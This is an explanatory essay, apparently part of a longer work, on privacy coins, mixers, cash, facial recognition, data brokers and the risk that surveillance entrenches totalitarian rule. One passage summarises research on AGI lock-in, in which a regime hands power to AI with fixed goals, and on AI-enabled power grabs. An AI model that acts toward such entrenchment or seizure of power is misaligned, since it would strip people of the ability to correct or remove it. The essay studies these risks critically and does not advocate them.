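
Bitcoin payments are pseudonymous. Anyone can see every transfer between numbered addresses, so a single record that ties an address to a name exposes all its payments. Monero, a privacy coin, hides the amount and the recipient, and mixes the coin being spent with 15 decoys. Malte Möser and colleagues (2018) found that simple elimination exposed the real coin in about 62 percent of the early transaction inputs that had decoys. Monero's developers have since made decoys compulsory and increased their number.

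A mixer adds privacy to an ordinary coin. Buterin, Illum and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance*, describe how mixers like Tornado Cash work:

1. Deposit. The user's software picks a secret number and computes two codes from it. She pays one coin into a shared pool and publishes the first code.
2. Wait. Other people pay in coins and publish codes of their own.
3. Withdraw. She publishes the second code from a new address, with a zero-knowledge proof that it shares a secret with one of the codes already in the pool. The proof does not reveal which one.
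4. Check. The pool's software pays out the coin and records the second code, so nobody can withdraw the same coin twice.

In principle the anonymity set is everyone who has paid into the pool. Pools usually accept only a fixed sum, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), because if somebody deposited 3.71 coins and withdrew 3.71 coins, the matching amounts would link the two transactions. Careless users still reveal the link in other ways, such as withdrawing to the address they paid from, which also shrinks the anonymity set for everyone else.

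### Delistings and prosecutions

Governments can restrict access to Monero without breaking its cryptography, because most people get cryptocurrency from exchanges, which need licences and bank accounts. Binance, the largest exchange, dropped Monero in February 2024, and Kraken stopped trading it in the European Economic Area later that year, ahead of an EU ban that takes effect in 2027. Monero's price still reached a record in January 2026, so people are finding ways to buy it, but a donor has to look harder for a seller, and a striking nurse has to find someone who will exchange the coins for rent money.

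Prosecutors have also gone after the people who build and run mixers:

| Mixer | Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado Cash | Alexey Pertsev | A Dutch court sentenced him in May 2024 to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed. |
| Tornado Cash | Roman Storm | A New York jury convicted him in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitter, but could not agree on laundering and sanctions charges. Prosecutors asked in March 2026 to try him again on those. |
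| Samourai Wallet | Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill | Both pleaded guilty to a similar conspiracy, and in November 2025 received five and four years. |
| Bitcoin Fog | Roman Sterlingov | He received twelve and a half years in November 2024. |

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit has since upheld Sterlingov's conviction, finding the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

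These prosecutions involved more than writing software. North Korean hackers sent hundreds of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash, and prosecutors showed that Samourai's founders had sought criminal customers. In November 2024 an appeals court held that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on Tornado Cash's self-running code, and the Treasury lifted them in March 2025. Even so, a programmer who wants to help dissidents can't easily stop thieves from using the same pool, and the chance of a five-year sentence would make many give up.

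### Excluding stolen money

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, thinks cryptography can separate the two groups. In an April 2025 essay, quoted at length in *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can't Be Trusted* (McDonald, 2025), he argues that people used to accept losing privacy because they assumed that governments meant well and societies were becoming more tolerant. He no longer believes either assumption. Data collected for a good purpose can also leak or pass to a worse government, so the safest course is to collect as little as possible. According to ForkLog, he also cites the secret ballot as an example of privacy that supports public order, because it makes voters harder to bribe or threaten.

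His answer to the crime problem is a design called Privacy Pools, in which a user who withdraws a coin proves that it came from a group of deposits that she chooses. Suppose five people each deposit a coin and everyone knows which one was stolen. The four honest users choose the group of four that excludes it, so that shops and exchanges will accept their coins. The thief has to include his own deposit, so his withdrawal is the only one that cannot exclude the theft. This identifies his coin without his revealing anything directly, while each honest user remains hidden among four people.

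This works only if the list of bad deposits is accurate and quickly updated. *zkMixer* (2025) argues that a thief can move coins to a new address that is not yet on any list, or launder them in the mixer before asking for a proof. It cites the analysis firm Elliptic's finding that about 70 percent of the money that had passed through Railgun, a privacy system that uses such proofs, came from a single hack. *Proof of Source of Funds* (2026) describes the opposite problem. An attacker can send stolen coins to honest people's accounts, which contaminates their money, so the attacker is no longer the only one with tainted funds.

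The larger problem for dissenters is that the method excludes whoever is on the list. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 deposits and a government labels 40 of them as coming from supporters of an extremist organisation. If exchanges insist on proofs that leave those 40 out, the other 9,960 users will comply and lose almost no privacy. The supporters' anonymity set shrinks from 10,000 to 40. Russia has already labelled Navalny's foundation extremist. Buterin and colleagues expect users to choose among several list providers, which would help where exchanges are allowed to accept more than one.

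Participants on Ethereum's research forum disagree about how far to accommodate the state. In *Ethereum Privacy*, a co-inventor of Privacy Pools defends such proofs as a way for regulators to tell good money from bad. He also recalls an earlier proposal by two of his co-authors to keep anonymous money legal but make users show a financial authority their transaction history, a rule that would have given Russia its list of donors. In *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy (90 % slash)*, another participant warns that developers would have no "magical immunity" if governments prosecuted them for adding anonymity. States can therefore outlaw such tools or cut them off from ordinary money, and Buterin's design helps only where the state tolerates some anonymity.

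### Guarantees of cash

Cash lets people pay anonymously without software, and some governments have begun to protect it by law. On 8 March 2026, Swiss voters put the supply of cash into their constitution. More than 73 percent supported the government's text, while 45.6 percent supported a rival from the Swiss Freedom Movement called "Cash is freedom", according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise* (2026). The adopted text obliges the state to provide cash, as Šedová (2026) explains in *Swiss reject "cash initiative" but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply*. The government told voters in its booklet that the text would not affect everyday life or create new tasks, as von Wyl (2026) notes in *Cash In The Constitution*, and shops can still accept only cards.

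The European Union is debating a stronger rule. A European Parliament committee wants to stop recipients from refusing euro cash, with some exceptions, and to guarantee access to it. The Council agreed its negotiating position in December 2025. On 10 November 2026, Piero Cipollone of the European Central Bank urged both to finish by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026). The EU therefore has no such rule to enforce yet. Access to cash is also a problem, because bank branches and cash machines are disappearing, as the consumer group BEUC (2026) points out.

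### Legal limits on facial recognition

Since 2 February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry at least four years in prison. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. These exceptions would not have allowed police to use live facial recognition against Nikolay Glukhin for protesting with a cardboard figure on the Moscow metro.

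The rules for retrospective searches are looser, although these searches can identify everyone at a march. Police must link the search to a crime and get approval within 48 hours unless they are making a first identification of a suspect. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The act also exempts national security.

Nobody has yet tested the EU's ban on live facial recognition in a case about protesters. Lawyers argued that Hungary's plan to identify people at Budapest Pride broke the ban, but the Hungarian system compared still images, which might not count as live. The police then dropped the cases. European data protection authorities have acted more firmly against Clearview AI, fining it a total of about €90 million in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands, but the company denies that they have jurisdiction and has kept operating.

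City bans in the United States have had similar gaps. In 2019, San Francisco became the first large city to ban police use of facial recognition, but the *Washington Post* found in 2024 that the city's officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them. In New Orleans, where an ordinance restricted facial recognition to searches for particular suspects, police received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years. Neither law applies to federal immigration agents, who use their own software.

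### Warrants for purchased data

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before making a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The ruling did not address agencies buying similar records from brokers. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed that gap. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to require a warrant for such purchases. Its law covers only state and local officials, so it does not stop federal agencies from buying Montanans' location records.

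The Federal Trade Commission has enforced some limits on data sellers. In December 2024 it acted against Mobilewalla, which had used phone data to estimate the ages and ethnicities of people at the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. It also banned the broker Gravy Analytics from selling data about sensitive places, but the order has an exception for national security and law enforcement, so it would protect protesters from advertisers more than from the police.

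### Identifying officials

Citizens can also use facial recognition to identify police. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition utilized by protestors around the world to identify police* describes several attempts from 2019 and 2020. After police in Portland, Oregon, tear-gassed Christopher Howell, he trained software on news and social media pictures of officers, who had replaced their name tags with numbers. It could recognise about 20 percent of the force. The city's new ban on facial recognition did not apply to individuals, so his project was legal. In Hong Kong, police arrested a man who had built a similar program. In France, the artist Paolo Cirio planned to exhibit photographs of 4,000 officers' faces, and the interior minister threatened legal action.

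Masks make identification harder, and amateurs who try to see past them make dangerous mistakes. After an immigration agent shot Renee Good dead in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, people asked AI tools to remove the mask from images of him. The software invented a face, and users put innocent people at risk by attaching their names to it, including that of the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. Journalists identified the agent as Jonathan Ross from court records of an earlier incident, which readers could check.

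From January 2026, California barred most federal and local officers from covering their faces on duty and required them to show identification. The federal government sued, arguing that a state cannot regulate federal agents and that identifiable agents and their families face attacks. In February a judge suspended the mask ban because it treated federal agents worse than California's state police, who were exempt. She let the identification rule stand, but an appeals court blocked it in April. Democrats in Congress demanded similar rules as a condition of funding the Department of Homeland Security, and Republicans refused.

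A badge number would address much of both sides' concern. It lets a court or an inspector trace an officer who has mistreated someone without giving a stranger the officer's home address. It works only if the agency investigates its own staff honestly, and the protesters in Minneapolis doubted that.

### Mutual transparency

The science fiction writer and physicist David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that people should stop trying to hide. He reasoned that cameras would keep getting smaller and cheaper, and that rules against them would mostly restrain ordinary people, since the powerful would watch anyway. He imagined two cities full of cameras, one where the pictures go only to the police and another where any citizen can look through any camera, including those in the police station. Brin thought people in the second city would be freer, because an officer who abused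 someone would know that others might be watching.

Recent history gives him some support. In May 2020 Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old passer-by, filmed a police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, and her video later helped a jury convict the officer of murder. In January 2026 bystanders' videos contradicted the government's account of how agents had killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. A few weeks later the administration announced the end of its operation there.

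Bruce Schneier replied to Brin in 2008 that openness does not make unequal people equal. A police officer who learns a citizen's name can search for her record, detain her or put her on a list, while a citizen who learns the officer's name can complain. In the crowd model, the state can impose a penalty itself, but the crowd can do so only through a court, a newspaper or an election. Both of Brin's best cases happened where juries and reporters could act on what people had filmed, whereas the Hong Kong programmer was arrested.

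Brin's proposal also assumes that everyone in the second city has the same amount to lose. Georgia Gilmore's pie buyers would have gained little from watching the police if their employers could watch them. But people can film officials on duty and still hide the names of pie buyers, and the Montgomery movement also combined openness with anonymity.

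## Whether lost anonymity could make a regime permanent

Some writers fear that a regime able to identify all its opponents would never fall. Dictatorships also have no independent juries to act on evidence like Darnella Frazier's video, which helped to convict a police officer. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for centuries or longer because nothing can remove it. Totalitarian states try to control nearly every part of life, whereas ordinary dictators mostly want to stay in power. In *The precipice* (Ord, 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls a world locked into a terrible form, with little or no value, an "unrecoverable dystopia" and ranks it with human extinction as an existential catastrophe.

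### How totalitarian regimes have ended

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare names three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: war, internal resistance and failed succession. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany after 12 years and Cambodia's Khmer Rouge after four. The Soviet Union lasted far longer but collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over. Of these forces, AI surveillance mainly threatens internal resistance, because opponents who cannot meet or write unobserved may never learn who else would join them.

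The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he points out that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. After Stalin, the Soviet Union could keep its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Communist rule was most secure while millions starved, and it softened only under new leaders who would not let such suffering continue. On this view, hidden sceptics inside the ruling party, whom street cameras do not find, are the danger to a regime.

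The crowds that helped end communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989 are weaker evidence against Caplan than they seem, because they came out after Gorbachev had signalled that Soviet troops would not rescue the local governments. A succession in Moscow had therefore made resistance much safer.

Removing only one of the three threats to a regime may do little to help it last. Suppose, for illustration, that in each decade a regime has a 10 percent chance of losing a war, a 5 percent chance of falling to resistance and a 20 percent chance of collapsing or liberalising after a change of leader. Its chance of surviving a decade is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 68 percent, which gives it a 2.2 percent chance of surviving a century. If surveillance ended resistance altogether, its chance of surviving a century would rise only to 3.7 percent. Even a regime with a total risk of 1 percent a decade would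 have just a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

The calculation assumes that the three threats are independent. If surveillance also stopped officials from plotting, successions would be safer for the regime, and the gain would be much larger.

### Removing the other threats

Caplan thinks freer countries did much to undermine totalitarian ones. Party elites could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its rivals and may eventually lose a war to them. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, since there would be no other countries to envy or fear. Caplan also worries about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose sceptics in the party and drugs that keep a dictator alive.

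*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) proposes a more direct solution to succession. A dictator would hand control to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the work people do with their minds. The system would not age, and its goals would not change. The paper argues that institutions run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

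Copying makes it plausible that a system's goals could be stored reliably. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each digit of the goals, compares them every year and restores the majority version. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a year, the chance that two or more go wrong in the same year is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about one in 100 million. Adding copies can make the chance as small as the owner likes, provided that the errors are independent.

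Storing a dictator's goals is easier than getting an AI to adopt them and apply them correctly in situations he never imagined, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The system would also need enough military and economic power to defeat everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such a lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely.

### Where the probabilities come from

Three published estimates bear on the risk, though they measure different things.

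| Source | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges and lasts 1,000 years or more | Next 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Someone uses new technology to entrench their rule | Roughly the next century | 0.3% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any of five causes, one of them dystopia | Next century | 2% |

Caplan offers his 5 percent as a guess and shows no calculation behind it. He lowers it to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raises it to 25 percent if the number drops to one. These figures imply that he puts the chance of a single world government at no more than about 20 percent, since 20 percent of 25 percent is already 5 percent. His estimate therefore depends mostly on his view of political unification and hardly at all on surveillance.

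80,000 Hours estimates the chance of entrenchment at about 1 in 330 by multiplying three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes it possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody tries, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. Guesses of 50, 50 and 20 percent would give 5 percent, while guesses of 10, 10 and 1 percent would give 0.01 percent. These results differ by a factor of 500, and it would be hard to prove either wrong.

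The published figure may have changed a lot. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, the researcher quotes it as about 1 in 30,000 and estimates that the risk is considerably higher. 80,000 Hours has said that it updated the article in response to feedback, but not whether it changed this number.

Ord's table has no separate figure for dystopia, which he includes in a 2 percent estimate that also covers nanotechnology, hostile aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

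The estimates are closer than they look. Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 percent is about 0.5 percent a century, less than twice the 80,000 Hours figure. But these are guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence, especially since Clare had read Caplan. None of the three shows how much lost anonymity would add to the risk.

### Armies and officials

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people have often decided whether a regime survives. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched although many expected a massacre, and the East German security forces let them pass. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners seeking to reverse Gorbachev's reforms collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

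One commander's refusal may not be enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders obeyed their orders.

Anonymity affects these decisions by helping to bring out crowds large enough to make soldiers hesitate and by letting officials sound one another out. In June 1953, Nikita Khrushchev and his colleagues secretly agreed to arrest Lavrenty Beria, and army officers helped them do it. Beria ran the Soviet secret police, the country's most powerful surveillance agency, but it failed to protect him. In 1964, other colleagues removed Khrushchev with the support of the head of the KGB.

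A regime that wanted to last would watch its own officials most closely. In *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that governments fall when a group with enough local military power coordinates a rebellion. Governments try to prevent this with spies and control of the media, and they apply the same methods even more strictly to the officials who do the spying and censoring. But other people have to watch those officials, and each added layer of people can also conspire.

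AI could end a regime's dependence on workers and soldiers. *New 80k problem profile* summarises the argument in Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that automation would make human labour less valuable and let a small group command a huge AI workforce. Clare adds that autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes, among other measures, building military AI that will not take part in coups or attack civilians, and requiring several independent people to authorise extreme actions.

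A regime's need for human cooperation is probably a more basic safeguard than anonymity. Anonymity helps a crowd gather, and the crowd can then win over human soldiers. If machines that obey one person replaced those soldiers, even a large anonymous crowd would have no soldiers to win over.

### What silence costs a ruler

Rulers who frighten people into silence also lose information. Caplan attributes some of the worst totalitarian mistakes to this, because warnings sound almost disloyal under such regimes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and about 30 million people starved.

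*Dictatorship and information*, a study of communist states in Europe and China, distinguishes between information that people volunteer and information that the state collects without their consent. AI surveillance makes the second kind easier to collect. An official who can search private messages does not have to rely on a provincial governor's report. But people who know that the state reads their messages will write loyal ones, so they will hide their real views in private as well as in public, where Kuran described the habit as preference falsification. A dictator who wants accurate information might therefore allow anonymous complaints about local problems such as drains and corrupt mayors.

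Bad information does not reliably bring rulers down, however. Mao stayed in power until his death, 14 years after the famine ended. A ruler's mistakes are most dangerous to him when a rival state can exploit them, and a world government would have no rivals. But surveillance can also provoke the opposition it is meant to detect. Research described in the Mail & Guardian suggests that anger at being watched can outweigh the fear.

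### Breaking rules in private

Surveillance could also hinder moral change without making a society totalitarian. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney argue in their July 2026 essay, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, that moral change depends on people being able to break rules. Same-sex relationships and marijuana were once illegal in the United States and widely considered immoral. Many Americans came to see them as moral while they were still illegal, and eventually they became legal. Schneier and Penney think this required a counterculture that could experiment and show others that nothing terrible followed.

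Moxie Marlinspike, who later co-founded Signal, made a related argument in a 2013 essay, soon after voters in Colorado and Washington had legalised marijuana. He argued that if the police had caught everyone who ever tried the drug, few voters would have had any experience on which to base their decision.

The history partly supports them. The Mattachine Society, an early American gay rights group founded in 1950, organised itself in secret cells, and many members used false names because they could lose their jobs if exposed. But later campaigners urged gay people to come out, because voters were more sympathetic once they knew that a friend or relative was gay. Secrecy let the movement survive its early years, but openness probably did more to persuade people, much as in Montgomery.

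Perfect enforcement might also get a bad law repealed sooner in a democracy. About half of American adults have tried marijuana, and a government that fined them all would soon face angry voters. Citizens of a dictatorship could not vote the government out. Voters can also learn from countries with different laws, such as the Netherlands, which has tolerated small sales of cannabis since the 1970s. A world with one set of perfectly enforced rules would have neither lawbreakers nor other countries' laws to learn from.

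Privacy also protects harmful rule-breaking. Husbands who beat their wives and priests who abused children relied on it for generations, and moral progress came from exposing them. Schneier and Penney do not explain how a society could protect only the rule-breaking it will later approve of, when nobody can know in advance which rule-breaking that will be.

Better surveillance would increase enforcement most for offences with no victim to complain, which are often the ones people disagree about. Robbery victims usually call the police, but people don't report each other for consensual acts, so police can enforce laws against those acts only by watching people. Domestic violence and child abuse are the hard exceptions, because they have victims who may be unable to ask for help.

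### The vulnerable world

The case for near-total surveillance starts from the possibility that anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to cause a nuclear explosion with common materials. Nuclear bombs turned out to be difficult to make, but a future discovery, perhaps in biology, might make some other weapon of mass destruction easy to produce. In his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Martin Rees likewise fears that a lone fanatic could synthesise a lethal germ.

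Bostrom argues that technology may at some point give very many people the power to destroy civilisation, and that a few of them will want to use it. He adds that governments cannot now stop everyone who secretly plans such destruction, and cannot reliably make one another cooperate. If all this is true, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless states become far better at preventive policing, global governance or both.

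The surveillance would have to be nearly total. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 potential attackers. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight. To reduce the expected number of successful attackers to 0.01, police could miss no more than about one in 800,000.

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could send help or the police. He accepts that building such a system would be risky even if nobody meant to abuse it. 80,000 Hours thinks it is a mistake to read his paper as support for a global surveillance state, because he describes what would follow if the world were vulnerable and does not claim that it is.

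The journalist Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, defends a milder form of the trade. Wright would let international inspectors search people's freezers for anthrax when evidence pointed to them, and he asks which people would rather lose: "Sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life?" Caplan calls this best-case thinking, because a world government with such powers could become totalitarian, with no free country left to oppose it. He adds that people have often exaggerated dangers to justify drastic measures.

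Existing estimates do little to settle whether engineered pandemics or lasting totalitarianism is the greater risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. If that risk stayed constant, it would reach about 29 percent over a thousand years, close to the 25 percent that Caplan assigns to lasting totalitarianism under a single world government. Each estimate is one person's judgement, and modest changes to either would reverse the ranking.

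### Monitoring with limits

How closely a state must watch people to prevent attacks depends largely on whether the dangerous technology has a bottleneck. Someone who wants to build a virus may have to order DNA from a company, which can check the order against a list of dangerous sequences without learning who gave to a strike fund. Vaccines, protective equipment and other defences would further reduce the need for monitoring. But if a weapon needed only household materials, there would be no distinctive purchase to check, and the state would have to watch people.

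Even then, it might learn less than Bostrom's officers would. Andrew Trask and colleagues (2020) call systems that release the answer to an agreed question and nothing else "structured transparency". For example, a sniffer dog can indicate that a suitcase contains explosives without anyone reading the diary inside. Software could similarly scan encrypted records for signs of a weapon, report only matches, and keep the person's name locked until several independent bodies agreed to reveal it.

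Secret sharing can enforce that last condition. Suppose the key to a name is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and gives three judges points on the line 7 + 3x: the first gets 10, the second 13 and the third 16. Any two judges can combine their points to work out that the line rises by 3 at each step and so starts at 7. One judge alone learns nothing, because a line through her single point could start anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders and much larger numbers, and can require any number of keyholders.

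The mathematics does not ensure that the keyholders are honest, and a government that appoints all three judges can open every file. The mathematics also does not limit what the software looks for. Officials could replace a list of dangerous germs with a list of banned pamphlets, and the system would work just as well.

As with live facial recognition, even a tiny error rate would produce many false alarms. Wrongly flagging one person in 100,000 each year would mean 80,000 innocent suspects worldwide.

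In August 2021 Apple announced a design of this kind, in which iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud storage with a list of known images of child abuse. Apple would not be able to see any results until an account had about 30 matches. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand that Apple add other images to the list. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 and later explained that scanning for one type of content could open the way to scanning for others.
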